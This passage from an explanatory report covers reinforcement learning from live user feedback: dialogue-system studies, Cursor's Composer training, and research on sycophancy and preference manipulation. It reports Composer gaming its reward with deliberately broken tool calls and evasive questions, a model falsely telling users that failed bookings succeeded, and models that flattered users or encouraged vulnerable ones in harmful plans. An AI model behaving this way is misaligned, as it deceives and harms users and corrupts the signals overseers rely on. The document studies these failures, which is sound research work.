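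The result also depends on the system having had little to learn. A policy that chooses among eleven actions based on four features is far simpler than a language model that writes every word. 680 conversations would not be enough to compare two slightly different opening questions.

### When users rate failures as successes

The researchers continued the experiment past the first 680 dialogues, and performance rose and fell in a cycle of about 1,500 dialogues. From around dialogue 1,500, users' ratings also no longer reflected whether the system had completed the tasks. The researchers had assigned each task, so they could check every call for the required information.

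| | Random policy | During learning | Simulator-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users rated the call a success | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| The system gave all the required information | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Completed tasks that users rated a success | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Unfinished tasks that users rated a success | 26% | 57% | 68% |

Gašić and colleagues suggest that users easily notice a failure when the system behaves irrationally, but give it the benefit of the doubt when it behaves sensibly. Users also forgot parts of their task, so they couldn't tell that something was missing. Another possible reason is that better policies fail in smaller ways. A caller who gets the right pub but not its postcode has more reason to report success than one who was told about a French restaurant instead.

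These errors weaken the reward as the policy improves. With the random policy, completing a task raised the chance of a good rating from 26% to 80%, which adds 10.8 points to the expected reward when a success earns 20. With the simulator-trained policy, it raised the chance from 68% to 94%, which adds only 5.2 points. If delivering the missing details took six more turns, with 1 point deducted for each, a policy trained on such ratings would get more reward by ending the call without giving them.

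In simulation, rating errors did more damage than speech errors. The system's success rate fell much further when the researchers gave it a wrong reward 30% of the time than when they corrupted up to half of the user's input. A POMDP system's belief state allows for misheard speech, but this system had no equivalent protection against a user pressing the wrong key. The 30% error rate was realistic, since users' ratings disagreed with the task check in 590 of 1,952 dialogues that the researchers later re-examined. In tests with a simulated user, a policy retrained on only the 1,362 consistent dialogues did better than one retrained on all of them.

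In 2013, the Cambridge group applied that filter during live training. *On-line policy optimisation of Bayesian spoken dialogue systems via human interaction*, by Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, describes a larger system with 129 features and 16 actions. The group trained it on the 1,081 of 1,274 dialogues in which the user's rating matched the task check, and this time learning was smooth. They had also increased the system's estimates of its own uncertainty, which otherwise shrank too quickly and made it settle on a mediocre policy.

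They then tested the policy on about 400 new calls and compared it with two policies trained on a simulator.

| Training | Success, as rated by users |
|---|---|
| 1,000 dialogues with people | 96.8% |
| 10,000 simulated dialogues | 93.5% |
| 100,000 simulated dialogues | 91.2% |

The difference between the first two rows is statistically significant, though it is based on the same kind of rating that the researchers had found unreliable. The difference between the two simulator-trained policies is not statistically significant, but Gašić and colleagues suspected that the longer training had overfitted the policy to the simulator.

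A shop could not use their filter on its own customers, because it works only when the trainer already knows what each user wants.

### Asking for a rating only when it helps

Real users also have little reason to stay on the line and rate a call. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) therefore trained a second model to predict whether a dialogue had succeeded. They used *active learning*, which means asking a person for a label only when the model is uncertain. After the first 50 dialogues, the system asked for a rating if the predicted probability of success was between 15% and 85%, and otherwise used the prediction as the reward. The model also allowed for mistaken ratings.

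The researchers trained three policies on 850 dialogues each, and the system asked users for a total of 454 ratings, or about 150 per policy. Between dialogues 500 and 850, users rated 90.9% of its dialogues successful, compared with 87.1% for a system that asked for a rating after every dialogue and took it as correct. Fewer ratings produced a better policy, probably because the reward model reduced the effect of careless ones.

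In the same study, a system that used the 2013 filter did worse, scoring 85.0% after 400 to 500 training dialogues. It needed about 700 dialogues to get 500 usable ones because people often reported success when the task check indicated failure, and the filter discarded those calls.

The reward model's mistakes were mostly failed calls that it classified as successes. In the 2,096 dialogues for which it did not query the user, it correctly classified almost every call that users rated a success but only 52% of the 204 they rated a failure, so it rewarded about 98 failed calls as successes. A policy could learn to produce more failures of this kind, and because the model classifies them with high confidence, it would not query the user about them.

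The method also needed data from people before it could start. It represented each dialogue as a list of 64 numbers, produced by a component the researchers had trained on 8,565 earlier calls.

### A new version every five hours

A widely used product can collect more feedback in a day than the Cambridge studies did in years. The first model Cursor trained on live users was Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that they trained it on which suggestions users accepted and rejected.

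Cursor reports that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the model had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement was that fewer unwanted suggestions interrupted them.

Composer, the agent, has longer exchanges with its users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that they turned to real users because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. They collect billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, convert users' responses into rewards and update the model's weights. They then run automated tests on the new version and release it if it shows no serious decline. The cycle takes about five hours.

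The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say that even on-policy rewards are noisy enough to require large batches, and that off-policy data would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour too far. Suppose users keep short edits more often than long ones. An update on that data makes edits shorter, which may be an improvement. Further updates on the same batch would make edits even shorter, although no user has yet seen edits that short. A new batch would include users' complaints about them.

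The updated Composer 1.5 did slightly better than the earlier version in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no baselines or margins of error, so readers can judge the direction of the change better than its practical importance.

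Training also exposed two flaws in the reward. The first involved tool calls, which Composer uses to do things like read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began to produce broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. If a failure scores −1 and a discarded example has no effect, a broken call avoids the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

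The other flaw was that Composer could avoid losing points for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because part of the reward came from its edits. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, while a question earns 0. Asking then scores better than editing whenever the chance that the user keeps the edit is below 50%. If the user's answer leaves that chance below 50%, asking again also scores better. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

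An assistant in that state may look considerate, since asking before a risky change is often right. Li and colleagues scored each question by the information it brought in. This would help to tell useful questions from evasive ones, but it needs a known correct answer, which Cursor's users do not supply.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model can less easily get away with exploiting the reward in live training, because real users want to get something done and will object. This is true only to the extent that their objections affect the reward. With the broken calls, Cursor's pipeline discarded the evidence of failure. In the other case, the company found the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, not from a fall in reward.

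Cursor still uses simulation alongside live training. According to Jackson and colleagues, simulated coding environments remain the main way to train coding models, and the live updates adjust a model that is already competent. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the model's progress to harder environments, 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and a new way of giving feedback on single steps.

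*Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) describes another deployed system, a code-completion tool at Tencent Cloud that learns from corrections instead of rewards. When the tool makes a suggestion, the system stores the code just before and after the place where the suggestion would go. It tracks what the programmer writes there and extracts the result when the programmer moves on. Another language model trims this code to the part the programmer needed at the time of the suggestion, and the tool is trained to produce that part. Users' acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

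This method needs only one conversation, because the user both shows that the assistant's answer was wrong and supplies the right one. It suits work that users finish themselves, but not the shop's conversations, because a customer will not write out the message the assistant should have sent.

### Rewards from ordinary replies

Users sometimes give feedback in their replies, such as "no, the bigger one". *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests. Another 26.5% repeated a request with feedback, such as a correction or an added detail, and 4.8% repeated one without feedback. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of users' messages were retries with feedback.

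Jin and colleagues' method, *reinforcement learning from human interaction* (RLHI), uses users' messages in two ways. When a user asks for a correction, the model rewrites its earlier reply to address it. If a reward model scores the rewrite at least as high as the original and the pair passes a quality check, direct preference optimisation makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. The model also receives a short description of the user's preferences, drawn from their past conversations.

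For the many requests that get no useful follow-up, the model writes 64 replies, and the reward model scores each one against the same description of the user. Training then favours the highest-scoring reply over the lowest-scoring one. This restores the comparison between several replies to one message, but the judge is a simulation with some knowledge of the real user, who takes no part in the comparison.

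The version with 64 replies won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of how well models follow instructions. The rewriting version raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but its training data for those tests came from simulated users who pointed out errors in mathematics solutions.

In these experiments, RLHI learned from recorded conversations rather than live ones. The researchers kept the users' messages from WildChat but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones written by Llama-3.1-8B. A user who wrote "make it shorter" was therefore talking about ChatGPT's original reply, and the new one may already be short.

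Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from the user's reply without generating a second answer. They take the conversation so far, *x*, the assistant's message, *y*, and the user's next message, *o*. The model calculates the probability of each token yᵢ in its message twice, once as usual and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. The score for the token is

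Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍₁…ᵢ₋₁₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍₁…ᵢ₋₁₎)

where y₍₁…ᵢ₋₁₎ is the part of the message before that token. The update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The method is a form of *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for one word. Suppose the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 0.7 and the comma after it 0.6. With the complaint in the prompt, these become 0.8 and 0.05. The score for "YES" is log(0.8/0.7), or 0.13, and the comma's is log(0.05/0.6), or −2.48. The update therefore barely changes the answer but discourages the explanation, whereas a single score for the whole message could not distinguish between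 them.

If the user changes the subject, the second set of probabilities is similar to the first, so the scores are close to zero and the model learns little from the irrelevant reply.

The researchers tested the method on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback, and then on 14,000 chosen at random. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model.

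| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (following instructions) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but show that ordinary replies contain a usable signal. Imitating the recorded assistant gave much worse results. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, imitation lowered the AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, while self-distillation raised it to 46.1.

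These conversations were also recorded, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assistant's messages, so the data were off-policy for every model in the study. Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested live updates, where the model adapted to one user's tastes over a few hundred exchanges, but another language model played that user. Cursor's updates are therefore the closest of these recent examples to reinforcement learning on live conversations.

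Self-distillation from the next message may also discourage good questions, just as imitating a model that is given the hidden goal can. Once the customer's answer about the kettle is in its prompt, the better-informed copy doesn't need to ask what should change. Cursor uses a related method for Composer 2.5, but the trainer writes the extra text, such as a list of available tools after the model calls one that isn't available. The trainer can make sure the hint contains only information that was available to the model at the time.

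### Late feedback and silent users

Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, which fits into a five-hour training cycle. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours at a time and to receive less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a finished result. By the time that feedback arrives, Cursor may have replaced the version that did the work. The company would then have to slow the cycle or accept off-policy data.

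A short wait before calculating the reward also favours results that look good at first. If a programmer accepts a hasty fix and removes it three days later, a reward calculated after an hour counts the fix as a success. Similarly, the customer buying the kettle may thank the assistant on Wednesday for promising delivery by Friday, but the shop won't know until the weekend whether the kettle arrived on time.

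In the self-distillation study, about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations selected for their feedback had no second message from the user. These users may have been satisfied, given up or left for an unrelated reason. A system that learns from behaviour often has to count the lack of a response as feedback. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open imitation of Cursor's Tab training, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed the Tab key within ten seconds.

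Users who give feedback are not a random sample of all users. Suppose a shop has 800 satisfied customers and 200 dissatisfied ones, and that 5% of the satisfied customers and 40% of the dissatisfied ones give feedback. The shop hears from 40 satisfied customers and 80 dissatisfied ones, so its satisfaction rate appears to be 33% instead of 80%.

A constant bias in who responds would do little harm, because a better assistant would still score higher. But training can change who responds. If a new version is so tiresome that only 10% of dissatisfied customers bother to complain, the shop hears from 40 satisfied and 20 dissatisfied customers, and the measured satisfaction rate doubles to 67% even though no more customers are satisfied. For the same reason, a fall in dissatisfied follow-ups is weak evidence of improvement by itself, and Cursor was right to report it alongside the share of edits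 that users kept.

Frequent users also influence training more than occasional ones. A policy trained on all conversations equally will suit a customer who writes every week better than one who writes once a year. The shop can limit how many conversations it uses from each person, as the 2011 study did by allowing each caller at most 40 tasks.

### Privacy and the cost of experiments

Training on live conversations uses whatever people type, including their addresses, their employers' code and things they would not tell a stranger. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and rules on how companies use this data. Consent is hard to define because a company can delete a stored conversation but cannot easily remove its effect on a model's weights.

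The company that holds the data can also be sold. SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor in 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. While the purchase was still under way, Cursor employees investigated a possible leak, as The Information reported in *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. Programmers who had agreed to let Cursor learn from their work had not necessarily agreed to share it with SpaceX, which also builds AI models.

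Some users will try to influence the training. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. If a group of customers complained whenever a shop's assistant refused an unjustified refund, and thanked it whenever it gave in, the updates would make it more likely to give in. Ordinary customers can also skew the updates unintentionally, by rewarding flattery.

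Training on real users also exposes them to the assistant's mistakes. In the 2011 trial, the system completed 53.8% of tasks during learning, compared with 63.7% for the simulator-trained policy. Over 2,960 calls, that is about 290 more unfinished tasks, although worse speech recognition may account for some of them. Those callers were paid and didn't really need a pub, but similar failures in a shop's assistant could leave customers with the wrong product.

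A language model starts out much better than a random policy, and it mostly explores by choosing between sensible messages. The remaining risk depends on what the assistant can do. Cancelling an order that may be impossible to restore is more serious than wasting a few seconds of the customer's time with a poorly worded question. Gašić and colleagues mention an older safeguard, hand-written rules that limit which actions a system may try in each situation. With such rules, the shop could let training vary how the assistant asks and explains, but still require the customer's confirmation before any change to an order.

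## When the assistant changes the user

Suppose the customer wants the larger kettle by Friday, but standard delivery can't get it there before Monday. The shop's assistant could find a courier who delivers by Friday, or it could keep saying that a few days make no difference until the customer stops caring about Friday and gives a thumbs-up. Both conversations end with a satisfied customer, so a trainer who rewards satisfaction reinforces both, even though in the second the assistant has changed the standard by which the customer judges it.

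When the policy's messages change the user, training can find and reinforce the messages that make the user easier to please. People's preferences also change on their own, and callers overrate failed calls without any encouragement.

### A reward function that can move

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model an assistant that can change its user as a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP), which has five parts, (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ). S and A are the states and actions of an ordinary MDP. Each θ in Θ is a possible *cognitive state* of the user, which includes anything that affects how the user evaluates the assistant, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, so the assistant's message can change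 both. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a user in cognitive state θ would give when action a leads from state s to state s′.

A POMDP can already represent a goal that changes, as when a caller changes their mind. The DR-MDP adds a reward function for each cognitive state, and each function scores every step, including those that happened while the user was in a different state. For example, a person who has left a cult can judge what its members told them when they joined.

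In the paper's main example, an assistant can either show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary views. Bob scores the assistant's actions as follows under each set of views.

| | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his ordinary views | 10 | −100 |
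| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his ordinary views and the trainer adds up the rewards Bob would give at each step, according to his views at that step. The first conspiracy theory gets a reward of −100, and each later one gets 100. Leaving him alone gets 10 per step. Over two steps, influencing Bob totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so influencing him gives the higher total over any horizon longer than two steps. Only severe discounting prevents this. In a conversation with no fixed end, influencing Bob is the better policy whenever the discount factor is above 0.55.

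Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for users who have two cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the user gives a higher average reward in the second state than any policy could earn by keeping them in the first, every optimal policy changes the user once the horizon is long enough.

### Which Bob should judge?

The trainer could instead let Bob judge the whole conversation by the views he held at the start, or by those he holds at the end. For a conversation of ten steps, the totals are:

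| Whose views count | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob's at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

Scoring by final preferences gives the assistant the most freedom to influence Bob. Influencing him scores higher even in a one-step conversation, because the converted Bob rates that step 100, while the unconverted Bob rates inaction only 10. A rating at the end of a call scores the assistant by final preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual training on human preferences does too, since people compare replies after reading them.

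Scoring by initial preferences protects Bob in this table, but not if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant meets him. The best policy then keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and converts him back if he stops believing. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Scoring by initial preferences can also lead the assistant to change the user. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and discovers that he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him.

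The paper examines five other objectives. Each either still allows unwanted influence or is so cautious that it can rule out any action.

| Objective | How it works | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Scores each step by the preferences the user would have had without the assistant | Still turns the reluctant poet into a poet |
| Constrained real-time | Scores by current preferences, but allows only policies that leave the course of those preferences unchanged | In most of the examples, only inaction qualifies |
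| Myopic | Considers one step at a time | Keeps showing conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believes them |
| Privileged | Scores everything by one set of preferences that the designer selects | The designer has to decide which Bob is right, and choosing the conspiracy theorist means converting him |
| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that every possible self would rate at least as highly as inaction | For Bob, only inaction qualifies |

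Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she scores at −100 while tired and at 100 once she has energy. Many people would approve of this nudge and disapprove of what happens to Bob. But the two problems are mathematically identical, so a rule based only on states, actions and rewards has to treat them alike. To distinguish them, somebody has to specify whether the influence is legitimate in each case.

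One objection is that the trainer could make θ part of the state, which would make the changing environment stationary. Carroll and colleagues reply that this leaves the reward undefined. The obvious choice is to let Bob judge each step by his views at the time, but an assistant trained on that objective converts him.

A harder objection is that converting Bob is right if the converted Bob really gains 100 per step. This assumes that both Bobs give points on a common scale, which ratings don't guarantee. If the original Bob could raise his penalty to outweigh the rewards from a long conversation, the converted Bob could raise his reward in response, and so on without end. This reply is persuasive about rewards learned from ratings, but it doesn't show that no common scale exists.

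The examples prove that each of the eight objectives can fail, but they don't show how often this would happen in real conversations or that a ninth objective would also fail. Several of the objectives also depend on a baseline of inaction, which is hard to define when a user has just asked the assistant a question, because silence or a refusal may also influence the user. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

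### What a shorter horizon fixes

Shortening the horizon prevents two kinds of influence. A policy trained on three-turn conversations can't learn to change users in ways that take ten turns. It also isn't rewarded for taking an early loss to get a gain that comes after the horizon, which is why Bob is safe when the horizon is two steps.

But a short horizon also leaves out the later harm that influence can cause. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better immediate response but makes the user lose faith in the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A system that maximises only the immediate reward chooses clickbait, while one with a long enough horizon learns to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

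Training on single conversations removes the incentive to change users slowly, but it also leaves out harm that appears later. The shop's assistant isn't rewarded for spending weeks lowering a customer's expectations. Its training signal also doesn't include the customer it talked out of a Friday delivery, who was annoyed by Saturday and now shops elsewhere. Asking users again and retraining doesn't necessarily help, because the people who answer may already have changed, as Bob would have if he had been converted and now asked for more conspiracy theories.

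### Singling out the users who can be exploited

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would teach a model harmful ways to please users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, a second language model predicted their ratings, and training reinforced the best-rated conversations and discouraged the worst-rated ones. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it doesn't need two replies to the same message.

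Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but its tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The trained model told users the booking had succeeded. In political conversations, it agreed with users however extreme their views. In a therapy setting, it encouraged people who wanted approval for violence or drug use.

At first, every simulated user gave good ratings to replies that approved of a harmful plan. The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, in which only "gameable" users rated such replies well and the others preferred sound advice. The model saw a description of each user, and the descriptions of gameable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving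 properly with nearly everyone else. A model gets more reward by treating the two groups differently, because a policy that treats everyone alike gets lower ratings from one of them. The effect persisted when the descriptions no longer presented users as gullible.

The remedies had mixed results.

- Mixing in standard safety data barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples.
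- Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.
- Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often gave the trained models about the same scores as the original. Safety data improved the scores of models that were still harmful in the therapy setting.

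Most of this behaviour exploited weaknesses that the users already had. The therapy conversations lasted a single exchange, and the user already wanted approval before it began. The closest case to Bob's involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. If the model persuaded them to do it, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The researchers wrote that good experience into the simulation and concede that it is unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning trains models to find and exploit vulnerable judges, but weak evidence that it trains them to make judges vulnerable.

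Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained eleven open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three of the same settings. Half of their simulated users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmful each model became with gameable users than with the rest, and correlated this gap with model size.

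| Setting | Correlation between size and harmful targeting |
|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 |
| Advice on a harmful action | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in the therapy setting because they found other ways to earn high ratings, but they were less safe in the other two settings. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute this difference to features such as whether the prompt gives the model the role of a therapist and whether the model has to infer a user's weakness from how they write. One trained model told an aspiring fashion model who was considering smoking to stay thin, "you'd be a fool not to try", but advised a cautious new parent to look for other ways to manage stress.

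The training algorithm also matters. As Eshuijs and colleagues describe it, the KTO experiment collected 160 conversations per round, one per prompt, and trained on the ten best and the ten worst. With 2% of users gameable, about three of the 160 conversations would involve such a user, and a very high rating could put any of those three in the top ten. They instead used GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt. GRPO can reinforce only what the model already writes fairly often, so the model's earlier safety training offers some protection.

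All eleven models date from 2023 or 2024, so neither study shows what the same training would do to a frontier model of 2026. Such a model might be better at both recognising vulnerable users and finding harmless ways to please them.

### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

OpenAI used real ratings of this kind in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

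The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and newer data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. OpenAI gives no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs data, so we don't know how much that data contributed.

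Checks before the release also relied on users' approval. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. An A/B test isn't an independent check if it measures the same approval that training has just increased.

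OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This means using a longer horizon, which has the advantages and risks that Carroll and colleagues describe. The change should help if people tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait, but long-term satisfaction will still reward flattery if being flattered makes people want more of it.

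Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to search more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

In a smaller set of conversations, the transcript showed that the harm had happened. Users who had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that the assistant had validated, still rated the conversation above average. Users who had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had drafted and then regretting it, gave ratings well below average. This is what we would expect from Bob's example. Ratings can reveal a harm that the user recognises, but a user who now holds a false belief sees no reason to rate the conversation poorly.

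These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. The bias in ratings also doesn't carry over directly into training. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's standard preference models to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the share of disempowering replies did not change much.

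In experiments, people also like agreeable assistants somewhat better. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic model 6–9% more than a non-sycophantic one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an assistant with an objective persona scored 3.76 for satisfaction, while the ordinary version scored 4.41. Even so, a sycophantic model's advice isn't necessarily harmful overall. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), advice from a measurably sycophantic model made people's choices more alike, and more accurate where there was a right answer. Making the model more sycophantic reduced this convergence.

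### How far people move

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much an assistant can change people's opinions in ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others had an unmodified version. At the end, some of this second group had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

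| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero on the attitude scale and indistinguishable from zero on the yes-or-no question. This was partly because the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But when Velez and colleagues adjusted for who had received the arguments, the effect was still only 0.068. A passing mention is also weaker than a sustained argument, and the sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212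 per open conversation.

Even a small effect can increase a policy's total reward if the policy collects rewards for long enough. Suppose each attempt to persuade a user lowers the reward by 1 point, and each persuaded user adds 1 point for every later message. An attempt that persuades 21% of users makes up the lost point, on average, after five later messages, while one that persuades 1% needs a hundred. The measured figures are about a political opinion, not users' standards for an assistant, so this example shows only how strongly the incentive depends on the size of the effect.

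Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about reinforcement learning. The chatbot had to steer conversations towards a subject that few people had raised, whereas a shop assistant that lowers a customer's expectations is already on the subject in every conversation. The chatbot was also following a deliberately restrained instruction, but training would search for whatever worked. However, the researchers chose a topic on which opinions should be easy to change, so an assistant might have less success with firmer convictions.

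Participants partly noticed what was happening. Those with the covert version were more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it, by 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. But they sent about as many messages as the others, so a live system rewarded for usage would probably not have detected their dissatisfaction during those eight weeks.

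### What a simulator with a fixed goal can't show

Most simulated users have a goal that stays the same whatever the assistant says. In DR-MDP notation, θ′ always equals θ. The initial, current and final preferences are then identical, so all three ways of scoring a conversation give the same result.

Suppose no courier can deliver the kettle by Friday. One version of the assistant tells the customer this and lets them decide, while another insists that Monday is soon enough. The table shows how the insistent version scores with two simulated customers, where a satisfied goal earns 1 point.

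| Simulated customer | Reaction | Score by the original goal | Score by the goal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal is fixed | Still needs the kettle by Friday | 0 | 0 |
| Goal can move | Comes to accept Monday | 0 | 1 |

With the fixed-goal customer, the honest version also scores 0, so comparing the two provides no training signal. Such a simulator has the advantage of not teaching an assistant to change people's goals. But it doesn't discourage an assistant that has learned to do so elsewhere, because the attempt has no effect. The habit persists through training unnoticed and first works on real customers.

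A fixed goal causes the opposite error when the customer has a good reason to change their mind. If the customer mentions that the kettle is for a caravan, the assistant might point out that the larger model draws more power than the caravan can supply. A real customer would be glad to keep the small one, but a simulated customer will keep asking for the larger one, and a judge who has been given the original intent will count the advice as a failure.

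Williams and colleagues could expose harmful strategies because they had written particular weaknesses into their simulated users. To detect influence more generally, a developer needs a user whose preferences can change and a record of the original preferences. Conversations that score well by the final preferences but badly by the original ones are then worth reviewing, although a person still has to decide whether the assistant manipulated the user or informed them.

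Such a simulator also needs a realistic rule for how much each message changes people's views, and language models are only moderately good at predicting this. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice. In some conditions, the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. Participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Leading models' predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, which accounts for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little.

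Either error would distort training. If simulated users are too easy to persuade, the assistant learns that persuasion earns reward. If they are too stubborn, the problem of the fixed goal remains in a milder form. Penalising manipulative language would not be a reliable substitute, because Shen and colleagues found that scores from four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion did not track how much people's beliefs had changed.

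## Choosing between simulated and live conversations

The shop can decide where its training conversations should come from by answering four questions in order:

1. Does success depend on how customers react, or only on an answer that a program can check?
2. How far do results with the simulator differ from results with people?
3. How many live conversations can the shop get, and how quickly?
4. What does a bad conversation cost the customer?

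### Changing only the user

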